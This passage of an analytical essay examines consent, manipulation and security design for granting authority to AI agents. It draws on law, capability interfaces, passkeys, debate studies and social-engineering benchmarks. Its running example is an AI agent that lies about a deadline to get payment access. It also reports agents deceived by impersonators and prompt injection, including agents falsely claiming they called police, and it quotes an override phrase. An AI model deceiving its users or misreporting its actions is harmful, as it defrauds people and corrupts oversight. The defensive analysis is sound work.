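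Freedom to choose can be a burden even when nobody lies. MinibearRex (2013), introducing the 2008 essay *Devil's Offers*, describes a world that constantly offers people temptations such as customised drugs or permanent escape into virtual reality. One lapse in a lifetime could ruin someone. The essay accepts people acquiring dangerous powers through their own efforts much more readily than a superior intelligence handing them over. Someone who holds a valuable capability is similarly vulnerable to a single lapse, because an attacker they have refused a hundred times still succeeds if they agree once.

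### How the law treats defective consent

A supporter of voluntary exchange can reply that no legal system accepts every "yes". English law, for instance, distinguishes between several ways of obtaining an agreement. The table applies that law's general approach to the bookkeeper, assuming that the agent's operator is the other party.

| How the operator gets her agreement | What is wrong with it | Usual legal result |
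|---|---|---|
| The agent gives her true and relevant reasons | Nothing | The agreement stands |
| The agent lies about a deadline | She relied on a false statement | The firm can have it set aside for misrepresentation |
| The agent abuses the trust she has placed in it | She did not exercise free judgement | A court may set it aside for undue influence |
| The agent threatens to expose her secrets | She had no acceptable alternative | The firm can have it set aside for duress |
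| The agent offers her £1,000 | She betrayed the firm she works for | The firm can have it set aside because of the bribe |

These rules cover particular defects in how people reach agreements, and writing them didn't require a complete theory of human values. That is a good answer to the claim that voluntarism must solve the whole alignment problem first. The last row also shows that the bookkeeper's consent isn't the only consent that matters, because although she took the bribe willingly, the authority she gave away belonged to the firm.

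*Undue influence* is the most useful doctrine here because a court can sometimes presume it without direct evidence of what happened in private. Under the House of Lords decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the weaker party generally has to show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the deal calls for an explanation. The other party then has to show that the decision was free, for example because the weaker party had independent advice.

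Cooling-off periods let people cancel a contract without proving a defect. Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most contracts made online or by phone within 14 days, without giving a reason. In the United States, federal rules give buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. Legislators expected some sellers to pressure people at home, so they gave every buyer extra time instead of investigating each conversation. These rights protect consumers, so they would not normally help a firm whose bookkeeper made a bad decision at work.

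The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation by machines directly. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits companies from selling or using an AI system when four conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
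3. Someone therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Fines can reach €35 million, or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for larger companies if that is more. The invoice agent's false deadline looks like a deceptive technique, but a regulator would have to decide whether a £9,000 loss was significant harm. A thief operating anonymously from another country has little reason to worry about the fine.

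### When nobody notices the manipulation

These laws work best when someone, not necessarily the person who made the decision, can find out what happened. The bookkeeper may never realise that the deadline was false, but an auditor can read the chat and phone the supplier. An investigator might also obtain the developer's records and see what the company trained the agent to do.

Investigators could even test for manipulation without identifying the technique. They could ask volunteers to respond to an agent's requests, some justified and some not. If people approved 90% of the justified requests and 30% of the others, they would still be telling them apart reasonably well. If they approved 90% and 88%, the agent would be winning approval almost regardless of the facts. The test works for invoices, where an accountant can establish the right answer. It would be much harder to run for decisions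 about politics or a person's way of life, because the investigators would first have to agree on which requests were justified, and the critic's objection about good and bad trades would apply again.

If no one can detect the manipulation even afterwards, rules that require proof of it will fail. A claim of misrepresentation requires a false statement, and a regulator enforcing Article 5 has to identify a technique and show that it affected a decision. The presumption of undue influence needs less evidence, but it still depends on the deal looking odd, so a careful persuader would avoid it by asking for something ordinary.

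Cooling-off periods still apply, but people use them only if they change their minds. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman gave her property to a religious sisterhood after taking a vow of poverty. The Court of Appeal accepted that she had acted under undue influence, but refused to return the property because she had waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood before asking for it. An AI that kept talking to someone could make such delays more likely.

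Some limits do not depend on the quality of a person's consent, so they work even when nobody can detect the manipulation. Courts will not enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery, however freely they signed it. Christiano favours restrictions of this kind on some binding commitments that AI might otherwise make easier, and calls them paternalistic. They would also prevent some people from making commitments that were good for them. That makes them too restrictive for most everyday transactions, but they seem reasonable for a few decisions that are both very harmful and impossible to reverse. A computer system can also block such a grant of authority before it takes effect, while a court usually hears about an agreement afterwards.

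## The case for making grants harder to manipulate

Some designers of capability systems think critics blame human judgement too much. When someone makes a bad grant, the screen may have hidden who would receive it, or even that it was a grant at all. A better screen could then have prevented the loss, however persuasive the attacker was. Bruce Schneier, who is outside the capability community, takes a similar view in *Security Design*. He asks why people cannot safely click on links in their email or plug in a USB stick, and blames the designers of computer security for demanding such unnatural caution.

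### Mistakes that begin on the screen

In the early 2000s, email worms such as MyDoom, Netsky and Sobig spread by getting people to open attachments. Ka-Ping Yee (2004) points out in *Aligning Security and Usability* that they would have spread even if the software had no bugs. On Windows and the Mac, double-clicking a document opened it, while double-clicking a program ran it with full access to the user's account. People who meant to read an attachment ran a worm instead, and had no way to tell the computer which of the two they wanted.

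Because Mac users already installed most programs by dragging them into the Applications folder, Yee suggests that double-clicking should run programs only from there and merely display files found anywhere else. A worm's author would then have to persuade people to install the worm, which is harder than getting them to look at an attachment. Yee considers the alternative of a box asking whether the user really wants to start the program a poor solution. Even with Yee's change, programs that people did install would still run with full access to their accounts.

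This proposal is based on a theory of what makes a system secure for its user. People have a rough idea of which programs and people can affect them, and what each can do. The system is safe to use if none of them can do more than the user thinks they can. On this view, security and ease of use conflict mainly when the computer lacks information about what the user wants, and designers often throw that information away.

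Yee calls warnings and confirmation boxes *security by admonition*. The program starts the request, often while the user is busy with something else and may lack the context to judge it. The computer can't determine exactly what the user would accept, so it gives some needless warnings and misses some real dangers. Outlook, for example, warned about viruses whenever someone opened an attachment, then offered to open the file or save it to disk, from where the user would presumably open it anyway. Needless warnings train people to dismiss later ones. Duettmann adds, in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, that security boxes often require an urgent decision without providing the information needed to make it.

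The alternative is *security by designation*, in which the system infers permission from something the user does anyway. Attaching a file to an email both identifies the file and lets the recipient read it, so the mail program does not need to ask for permission separately.

Yee also gives ten guidelines for interfaces through which people grant authority. The table applies them to the button that the bookkeeper pressed to share the firm's mailbox and payment account.

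| Guideline | What the interface should do | What it could mean for the "share" button |
|---|---|---|
| Path of least resistance | Make the most natural way to do a task the safest | Sharing one email takes less effort than sharing the mailbox |
| Appropriate boundaries | Separate things along lines that matter to the user | Reading mail and sending mail are separate choices |
| Explicit authorization | Pass on authority only when the user does something they understand as granting it | The agent gets nothing until she presses the button |
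| Visibility | Let the user review who holds what | A list shows everything the agent can use |
| Revocability | Let the user withdraw authority where possible | She can remove items from that list |
| Expected ability | Avoid suggesting powers the user lacks | It does not offer to recall money already sent |
| Trusted path | Keep other programs from faking or altering the channel through which the user grants authority | The agent can neither draw the button nor press it |
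| Identifiability | Make the same things look the same and different things look different | She cannot mistake the payment account for the invoice folder |
| Expressiveness | Let the user state the policy they want | She can share one supplier's emails for one day |
| Clarity | Show the effect of a grant before it happens | It states that the agent will be able to pay anyone |

### A file picker that hands over one file

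The standard example of designation is the box in which people choose a file to open. On an ordinary desktop, the program receives the name of the chosen file and then opens it using its general right to open the user's files. The choice tells the program what the user wants but does nothing to limit it. Yee describes how a *trusted file picker* would work instead:

1. The program starts with access only to its own files and a limited amount of working space.
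2. When the user clicks "open", the operating system displays the picker. The program does not draw it and cannot see the list of files in it.
3. The user chooses a file.
4. The picker gives the program a *file handle*, a token that opens that file and no other.

The user does the same thing as before. This works like `cat < foo.txt`, where the shell opens the file and passes the open connection to `cat`, but it also works for people who have never typed a command. Yee proposes doing the same for email. Choosing a name from the system's address book would give a program permission to email that person, so a worm without that permission could not mail itself to everyone in the book.

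Some programs, such as search tools and disk utilities, don't fit this pattern because they need to read the whole disk, and nobody wants to select every file by hand. Yee suggests that users could give a program this wider access by installing it in a special folder for disk tools. An attacker could still tell someone to put a harmful program there, but the person would have to take an unusual step.

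Engineers have built working versions. CapDesk, an experimental desktop built on capabilities, used a trusted picker, and most of its design met all of Yee's guidelines except visibility and revocability. Polaris, a project at HP Labs, brought the same idea to Windows without changing the operating system or the applications. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it into a folder that belonged to a restricted account, started Excel in that account, and kept the two files in sync. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet but could not read the user's other documents. An early test version did not limit network access, so the virus could still have sent the open document to a competitor.

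Polaris also let users start a program in the ordinary way, with all their own permissions, if the protected version caused problems. That was sensible for a tool that had to work with old software, but an attacker could tell users that a file "only opens properly in normal mode".

In *Not One Click for Security*, Karp, Stiegler and Close (2009) applied designation to sharing files between people and between one person's machines. Their program, SCoopFS, checked the server's identity, controlled who could use each file and encrypted everything in transit. Users saw none of this, because they gave the program all the information it needed for security decisions simply by choosing files and recipients as usual.

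A trusted picker stops a program from treating a harmless click as permission to access everything, but the user can still choose the wrong file. If the invoice agent tells the bookkeeper that it needs the payroll records to explain a discrepancy, and she selects them in the picker, it will receive them.

### The trusted path

Files are only one of the things that programs ask for. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, extended designation to cameras, location, text messages, the clipboard and data held by other applications. They did so with *access control gadgets*, which are buttons that the system supplies and applications display. Taking a photo works like this:

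1. The application asks the system to place a camera button at a certain point in its window.
2. A separate trusted program, which alone controls the camera, draws the button.
3. The user presses it.
4. The system reports the press to the trusted program and identifies the application that displayed the button.
5. The trusted program takes one picture immediately and passes it to the application.

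The application never controls the camera, so it cannot keep its permission and take the picture later, when the phone may be pointing at something else. For a video, access begins when the user presses "start" and ends when the user presses "stop."

This works only if the button the user sees is the real one and the press comes from the user. It therefore needs a *trusted path*, a channel between a person and a system that other programs can neither imitate nor alter. Roesner and colleagues protect both what the user sees and what the user enters. No application can draw over a gadget, and the gadget turns grey and stops working if anything covers part of it. It becomes active only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that a program can't put it under a finger that is already moving. Programs cannot generate clicks for one another, and the system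 draws the mouse pointer so that a fake one can't mislead users about where they are clicking. By default, an advertisement inside a news page cannot display a working gadget, because readers might think they were granting access to the newspaper.

An application could still draw a fake camera button, but pressing it would grant no authority. Passwords lack this protection, because a person can give one away by typing it into a convincing fake login box.

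Roesner and colleagues then reviewed 631 published security flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Seventy concerned access to the user's own resources, and the new design would have ruled out 61 of them. Most of the other nine involved harmful content passing from one application to another. Android at the time asked for permanent access when the user installed an application, but only five of the 100 popular Android applications they examined needed it. People's expectations were closer to the new design. In a survey of 139 people, more than 40% wrongly believed that programs could read the clipboard only when the user pasted from it.

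The same paper describes two ways around its own protections. A game of noughts and crosses could use location buttons as its circles, so that players share their location by making a move. Another program could display a message saying that Ctrl-V wins the game, when it actually pastes the clipboard's contents into the program. In both cases the control is genuine and the user really does press it. Roesner and colleagues admit that such tricks may be easier with gadgets than with intrusive warnings. They answer that warnings are also vulnerable to tricks, that people learn to click through them, and that a company caught running such a game would struggle to claim it was an innocent mistake. The risk of being caught may deter companies with a reputation to lose, but it would do little to deter a thief who can't be traced.

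### Signing what the screen shows

A trusted path is much harder to provide if the attacker controls the computer the person is reading from. Suppose the bookkeeper enters a payment of £900 to a paper supplier. Malicious software leaves the correct details on her screen but sends the bank a different account number. The bank asks for a six-digit code from her phone, she types it in, and the payment goes to the thief, because the code shows that she is present but isn't tied to the payee.

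A *digital signature* can supply that connection. It is a code that a device calculates from a message using a secret key, and changing one character of the message makes it invalid. On its own, though, a signature covers only what the device signed, which may not be what the person read. Designers close the gap with a rule known as "what you see is what you sign":

1. The computer sends the payment to a separate device that has its own screen and holds the key.
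2. The device works out the payee and the amount from the message itself and displays them.
3. The bookkeeper compares them with what she meant to pay, and presses a button on the device.
4. The device signs exactly the details that it displayed.
5. The bank checks the signature against the payment it received, and rejects the payment if anything has changed.

European Union rules on electronic payments require something similar. The code that approves an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and the payer must be able to see both.

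The display has to be complete and readable. Owners sign blindly if the device shows them a long string of letters and digits, or leaves out the line that changes who controls an account. The device also has to be out of the attacker's reach. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an AI agent may have taken over a person's computer, a service can tie an approval to that person only through a trusted device, or an equivalent, outside the agent's control. The proof does not address whether the person understood the request or merely rubber-stamped it.

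The bookkeeper could follow all five steps and still lose the money. If an email has convinced her that the supplier has moved to a new bank, the account number on the device will match the one in the email, and she will sign. The firm may even be worse off in the dispute that follows, because the bank has strong evidence that she approved that exact payment.

### Names the user has chosen

The bookkeeper in that case can't tell from an account number whose account it is. Names are easier to read, but attackers can choose names too. Yee discusses a fraud in which an imitation of the payment service PayPal ran at paypai.com. The computer can't determine whether someone who goes there was misled or really wants to visit paypai.com, because the intention "resides only in the user's mind". Designation does not help much either, because the victim only clicked on a link, and the attacker had chosen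 the address.

*Zooko's triangle* is the claim that no kind of name can be global, secure and memorable at once. A long cryptographic key is global and secure, but nobody can remember it. A domain name is global and memorable, but anyone may be able to register one that looks similar. "Mum" in a phone's address book is memorable and hard for a stranger to take over, but it isn't global, because it means a different person on another phone.

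*Petnames* combine the first and third kinds. According to Financial Cryptography (2005), designers had passed the idea around by word of mouth until Marc Stiegler of HP Labs wrote an introduction to it. In the bookkeeper's case it would work as follows:

1. Her system identifies each supplier by a cryptographic key that an impostor cannot copy.
2. When she first deals with a supplier and has checked who it is, she gives it a name of her own, such as "Paper, Leeds".
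3. The system shows that name whenever a message or payment request comes with the supplier's key. It appears in a part of the screen where other programs cannot draw.
4. A thief can copy the supplier's company name, logo and writing style, but has a different key, so "Paper, Leeds" does not appear.

The thief cannot find out which name to imitate, and displaying the right name inside the message would not make it appear in the protected area.

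*Petnames: A Humane Approach to Secure, Decentralized Naming* (Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues, 2025) extends the scheme to parties the user has not yet named. If Ben gets a call from a woman he hasn't saved, his phone might show the *edge name* "Alyssa ⇒ Jane Nym", meaning that his friend Alyssa shares the number with her contacts under that name, which may differ from the one she uses on her own phone. A name that a caller only claims to have is a *proposed name*, which the phone marks differently. When a second branch of a pizza chain rings Ben, it appears as "Pizza Piano.2" so he does not confuse it with the branch he already knows.

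Browsers are harder to adapt than phones. A browser controls the strip at the top of its window, including the address bar, and the web page controls the area below. But a page can request full-screen display, and could then draw a fake strip showing a false name. Lemmer-Webber and colleagues also suggest that registries could sell similar-looking addresses as a package, so that the owner of paypal.com would also own paypa1.com.

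Petnames have practical problems even when the display is secure. People have to notice that a familiar name is *missing*, which is easy to overlook. Petnames also take work to maintain. ianG (2013), who built a payment system on them, reports in *Petnames & Zooko's triangle* that too many things needed names. A user and everyone they dealt with might each have many accounts and means of payment, and the address book became unmanageable. A bookkeeper with 400 entries may accept whatever name the system proposes, but petnames protect her only if she checks it.

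An attacker who understands the system would therefore try to get a key into her address book. The attacker might write that the supplier has replaced its systems and ask her to save the new key under the old name. If she does, every later request from the attacker will carry a name she trusts. Edge names could spread the mistake to colleagues who rely on her list. A petname also shows only that this is the same party as before, which would not have helped her with the invoice agent, because she already knew which agent she was talking to.

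### Logins with nothing to type

Designers can protect passwords without relying on people to notice a missing name. *Petname Tool*, a paper on a browser add-on that displays petnames, proposes that the browser use a site's cryptographic identifier to decide which password to fill in. The user would never type the password or even know it. A false site would have a different identifier, so the browser would have no password to give it, even if the user was in a hurry.

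*Passkeys*, which many websites now offer, go further by replacing the password altogether. The bookkeeper would set one up at her bank and use it like this:

1. Her phone or computer creates two matching keys for the bank's web address. It keeps the private key and gives the bank the public one.
2. When she logs in, the bank's site sends a random number.
3. The browser passes the number to her device, together with the address of the site that is actually open.
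4. The device looks for a key that belongs to that address. If it finds one, it asks for her fingerprint or PIN and then signs a message that includes the number and covers the address.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

On a site that looks like the bank's, the search in step 4 finds no key, because her device has none for the false address. This is true even if the thief runs the real bank's site in the background and forwards its random number to her, which is how thieves capture six-digit codes. The bank would also reject a signature that covered the wrong address. She can't read the private key aloud to a caller who claims to be from the bank, because she never sees it.

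Petnames need the bookkeeper to notice something, while an address-bound login works even if she is deceived about which site she is on. Of all the designs here, it comes closest to protection that doesn't depend on the person, but it covers only the login. *Petname Tool* warns that users would still have to check the site before typing in other secrets, such as a credit card number. If the bank also accepts a password, a thief can claim on a false site that passkeys are out of order and ask for her password. The thief can also try to persuade the bank's staff to register a new device, or phone the bookkeeper and talk her through a payment on the bank's real site, where her passkey will work normally.

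### Matching an intention and protecting it

All of these designs make a grant match what the person making it intends, but they do not protect that intention from manipulation. Yee treats security and usability as ways of fulfilling the user's expectations. This protects someone who expects to read an attachment and would otherwise run a worm, but it would not have protected the bookkeeper, because she expected the agent to gain the use of her payment account.

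She wanted the supplier to keep delivering, and she decided to share the payment account to make that happen. A good interface ensures that she shares only the capability she chose to share, and only with the agent. But the lie about the five o'clock deadline influenced her earlier, while she was still deciding what to do.

The boundary is somewhat blurred, because a clear screen can also influence what people decide. If the "share" button showed that the agent would be able to pay anyone, the bookkeeper might stop and think. This would hinder attackers who rely on people misunderstanding the consequences of a grant. But the system can display only what each capability permits, not whether a supplier is about to stop deliveries.

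Duettmann recommends applying Yee's principles to AI interfaces too, and reports AI researcher John Wentworth's worry that someone might ask an AI whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed, and take a reassuring answer as evidence that the AI is safe. A chat window makes this mistake easy because the request and the reasons for granting it appear in the same place and come from the same source. Designers could have the operating system describe the effects of a grant, and could place the invoice and the ledger beside the button. But the bookkeeper would still have to read them while the agent told her there was no time.

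A persuasive agent also undermines one of the arguments for designation. Yee prefers designation to warnings partly because the user starts the grant and so has the context to know why it makes sense. But the agent can use the chat window to suggest the grant, give reasons for it and explain which items to select. When the bookkeeper selects them, the system receives the same input as if the grant had been her idea. The agent has in effect made a request without triggering the warning box that would normally appear.

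Effortless grants can therefore be a disadvantage when someone is trying to manipulate the person making them. Yee accepts that warnings are necessary where people are likely to grant something they do not want. A firm could reasonably keep one-step grants for things whose loss would do it little harm, and require a cap, a delay or a second approver for the rest.

Supporters of better interfaces can fairly answer that their designs still make the attacker do more. With a trusted picker, the thief who sent the false invoice viewer would have to give the bookkeeper a reason to hand it the payroll records, and many people would find that request strange. This is probably a large improvement against a clumsy fraudster but may be a small one against a very good persuader, who needs only a better story, because no interface can control how hard it is to invent one the bookkeeper will believe.

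## The case for AI advisers at the moment of granting

Even with a better screen, the bookkeeper has to judge the agent's story by herself. Some people who worry about persuasive AI would give her an *AI adviser*, an AI system that works for the person making a grant and checks the request before it goes through. This is much like hiring a lawyer when the other side has a skilled one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can already beat expert human persuaders in text conversations. If that is right, training may never make the bookkeeper a match for the best machine persuaders, but another machine might be.

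### Negotiators, filters and fiduciaries

In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann imagines an assistant that knows its owner's goals and negotiates while the owner sleeps. In one version, the software lists the possible terms of a contract, such as the payment date, and both sides rate them. It then proposes a deal that neither side could improve for itself without making the other worse off. Because the sides exchange ratings instead of arguments, an eloquent negotiator gains little. But the ratings still depend on what each side believes. A bookkeeper who thinks deliveries will stop at five o'clock will rate fast payment highly, and the software will propose a deal that favors it.

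Duettmann also suggests that people could publish their negotiators' code, so that each side can check how the other side's negotiator will act. This works for a simple rule, such as releasing Alice's half of a project once Bob's half arrives. Checking a language model is much harder, because nobody can reliably tell from its code how it will answer a given message.

Other writers worry that taking arguments at face value could become a security weakness. This would happen if anyone could give a program a conclusion and a description of an audience, and get back the arguments most likely to convince those people. People might protect themselves by ignoring clever arguments and asking only whether the speaker seemed friendly, but they would miss the good arguments too. A *trusted filter* would screen such messages and pass on what deserved people's attention. The bookkeeper could use one,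 because some invoices really are wrong and she can't simply distrust every report of a mistake.

All of this depends on whether the adviser serves the customer's interests. A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a trustee or a lawyer, whom the law requires to put another person's interests ahead of their own. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that hold personal data, and others have since applied the idea to AI assistants. The duty would fall on the company that provides the adviser, since nobody can sue a program. That company could not, for instance, take commission from suppliers whose invoices its adviser approves. Critics of Balkin's proposal replied that company directors already owe duties to their shareholders, whose interests may conflict with the customer's. A fiduciary duty would also do little about honest mistakes, except help the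 customer recover its money if the provider had been careless.

### How a request would pass through the adviser

Suppose the firm's owner writes some instructions one quiet morning, months before the invoice agent arrives. The adviser may approve payments of up to £500 to existing suppliers, and no more than £2,000 a week in total. Nobody may share the mailbox. Before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, they must call the supplier on a number already on file. A request would then go like this:

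1. The invoice agent sends its request to the adviser. It no longer has a chat window with the bookkeeper.
2. The adviser fills in a fixed form: which capability the agent wants, for how long, what it could do with it, and why it claims to need it. It copies none of the agent's sentences.
3. The adviser checks each claim against records that the agent cannot change, such as the ledger and the supplier's past emails.
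4. It compares the request with the owner's instructions.
5. It approves a request that passes the checks and stays within the limits. If something looks unusual, it holds the grant until the next morning and sends the bookkeeper the form. If the instructions forbid the request, it refuses and sends her a record.

The table applies this to the request that cost the firm £9,000.

| What the agent wrote | What the bookkeeper would see |
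|---|---|
| Three invoices do not match the ledger | Claim: three mismatches. Check: all three invoices match |
| The suppliers have probably emailed corrections, which it could find in the mailbox | Request: read all the firm's mail. The owner's instructions forbid this |
| A supplier will stop deliveries at five o'clock unless it is paid £9,000 | Claim: payment due today. Check: no supplier has sent such a notice |
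| It will pay once it has found the right bank details | Request: pay anyone any amount. This is above the adviser's limit |

The adviser has to read the ledger and the mail to make these checks, so the firm must trust it with information that the invoice agent is not allowed to see.

### If she never reads the persuader's words

The form removes most of the ways a skilled persuader could influence the bookkeeper. The agent can't flatter her or remind her of past favours, and it can't change its approach when she hesitates because it never learns that she did. A form with 20 kinds of access, 5 durations and 10 standard reasons allows only 1,000 different requests, or about 10 bits of information, while a paragraph of free text can carry hundreds of bits. The firm could check all 1,000 requests in advance for any that staff tend to approve when they shouldn't.

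An agent can still get a lie through by falsely choosing one of the ten standard reasons, which might include "Supplier threatens to stop deliveries". The form removes the detail that made the lie convincing, but the bookkeeper then depends on the adviser to check the reason. If the supplier normally makes threats by phone, the adviser may have no record to consult.

An honest agent that discovers a new kind of fraud will also have no standard reason that fits, and adding a box marked "other" would let free text back in. The bookkeeper can no longer notice an odd phrase that the adviser missed. The adviser controls only the channels that pass through it, so a thief can still phone her.

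### What people gain from a second AI

The closest experiments test a weaker kind of help, in which people still read the persuader's words and a second AI argues back or adds warnings. Some people hope that the truth would win if every side had equally good software for making arguments. Sceptics see little sign of this in two decades of widespread internet use, but think it might happen in some areas with the right rules of debate.

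In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a set of rules called *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally able AIs defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The bookkeeper's chat with the invoice agent was a consultancy in which the AI argued for the wrong answer.

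In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates in which the debaters could quote from a text that the judges could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This is encouraging because it suggests that skill in argument can favour the truth when both sides have it. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work without a hidden text did not consistently find that debate beat simply asking the judge.

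Two newer studies asked people for an answer before and after they heard from the AIs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific subjects and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief.

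| Study | AI help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI, assigned a side | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two AIs, opposite sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI, assigned a side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AIs, opposite sides | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The changes with one AI were small overall, but participants often moved towards whichever answer it defended. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the participant began with the right answer and the AI argued for the wrong one. After three rounds of conversation, only 49.3% were still right. When the participant began with the wrong answer and the AI argued for the right one, 74.7% ended up right.

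A second AI arguing the other side made people more accurate, but about 30% of their final answers after debate were still wrong in the earlier study and 42% in the later one. Both studies used the same model on each side, but the bookkeeper's adviser might be weaker than the persuader. A firm also wouldn't want an adviser that always argued against the request, because staff might come to ignore it, as they do needless warnings.

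Warnings are a less demanding form of help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing them towards risky financial decisions. For about half of them, the screen marked manipulative replies and offered to explain the tactic and the aim behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less in the chatbot's direction than those of the other participants.

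This is a large effect, but the warnings came from the manipulator's own plan, which it had to state before writing each reply. A real adviser would have only the text. The team tried an AI classifier that worked from the text, and its agreement with two human readers was between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two readers agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to correct warnings than of whether an adviser could supply them.

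*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a separate AI that worked from the conversation alone. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. Without help, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, and with a warning at the moment of steering they still followed 53.7%. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each warning had a significant effect, though with groups of about 30 the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. A warning leaves the decision with someone who is still talking to the persuader, which is a reason to let an adviser put the grant on hold as well.

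### A new deputy to talk round

An adviser that reads the persuader's messages for the bookkeeper can itself be persuaded. It holds some authority and takes input from strangers, so it could become a confused deputy. Carro and colleagues also used AI models to judge arguments made by Claude Opus 4.5. The older Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after a single AI argued an assigned side. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models gained little or got worse. An adviser much weaker than the persuader might judge better without reading the persuader's messages.

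*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) directly tests social engineering against AI agents. It has 320 tasks, written with help from anti-fraud specialists and set in a simulated world of more than 30 applications, including payments, shopping and work. In each task, an AI attacker impersonates someone and tries to get the agent to send money or reveal sensitive information. The attacker can only send messages, as an ordinary fraudster would. The tasks vary in how much the attacker knows about the victim and whether the agent can check the attacker's story.

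All 11 models gave in to the attackers in some tasks. In Chinese, the attacks' success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B. Across the ten models tested in English, the range was 38.8% to 94.4%. The agents rarely checked what the attackers told them. In the Chinese tasks, they verified on average about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. Some agents also reported having called the police when they had not. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent had no means of checking.

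These were general assistants with money to spend, and an adviser with a fixed form and narrow instructions should be harder to fool. A safety prompt reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4 in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%. But the figure rose to 45% when the attackers also included commands to the model in their messages (*prompt injection*). The bookkeeper doesn't have an equivalent weakness, because writing "ignore your previous instructions" on an invoice wouldn't make her pay it.

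The adviser might also favour its maker's interests. A company that sells both invoice agents and advisers has a reason to make the adviser lenient towards its own agents. Its customers would find this hard to notice because they see only what the adviser shows them.

### Meta's support assistant

A 2026 case shows what can happen when a company lets an AI system act on strangers' requests. Meta's AI support tool could send password reset links to people locked out of their Instagram accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, another part of the system should have checked that the email address a person gave was the one registered to the account, but it did not because of a bug. Outsiders received links for accounts they did not own, and could log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires proof of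 identity beyond the password.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images and messages briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

Meta maintains that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames the missing check. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how attackers simply asked the chatbot to use their address, and it did. The two descriptions of the failure are compatible, because the chatbot's job was to turn requests into actions, and Meta had relied on other software to decide who was entitled to those actions.

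The attackers hardly needed to argue, so the case is poor evidence that attackers can out-argue an AI and better evidence about where to put authority. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, an opinion piece, points out that a more capable model in the same position would have handed over the same accounts. It recommends that separate software check who is logged in, since an attacker controls the conversation but not the login record. The piece also suggests that a human support worker would have become suspicious and refused. Some would have, but fraudsters were deceiving human support staff long before chatbots took over the job.

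### Testing, confining and limiting the adviser

Supporters can accept all this and still prefer an adviser to an unaided bookkeeper, because engineers can test and correct a program in ways they can't with her. They can attack it 10,000 times, reset its memory after each attempt, correct it and start again. In a study by He and colleagues, training Qwen3-8B against an AI attacker that kept devising new tasks cut the attack success rate in the original Chinese tasks from 84.3% to 38.8%. The trained model refused only 5% of legitimate requests.

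Good tests are hard to write, however. Against the untrained Qwen3-8B, attacks that AI models designed without human help succeeded 31.3% of the time at best, while human-designed attacks succeeded 84.3% of the time. A firm that tested only with the AI-designed attacks would have thought its adviser far safer than it was. Attackers can also practice on an AI adviser in a way they can't on a human bookkeeper. If the adviser is a commercial product, a thief can buy a copy, try messages in private until one works, and then send that message to every firm that uses the product.

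Confinement limits the harm a deceived adviser can do, even if nobody anticipated the attack. Because the adviser is a program, a capability-secure system can let it read the ledger, the mail and the owner's instructions without giving it a network connection or direct access to the payment account. It could approve small payments through a go-between program that enforces the £500 and £2,000 limits, so a completely deceived adviser could approve at most £2,000 of bad payments in a week. Because the adviser can only fill in boxes on the fixed form, it also has little opportunity to manipulate the bookkeeper on its maker's behalf.

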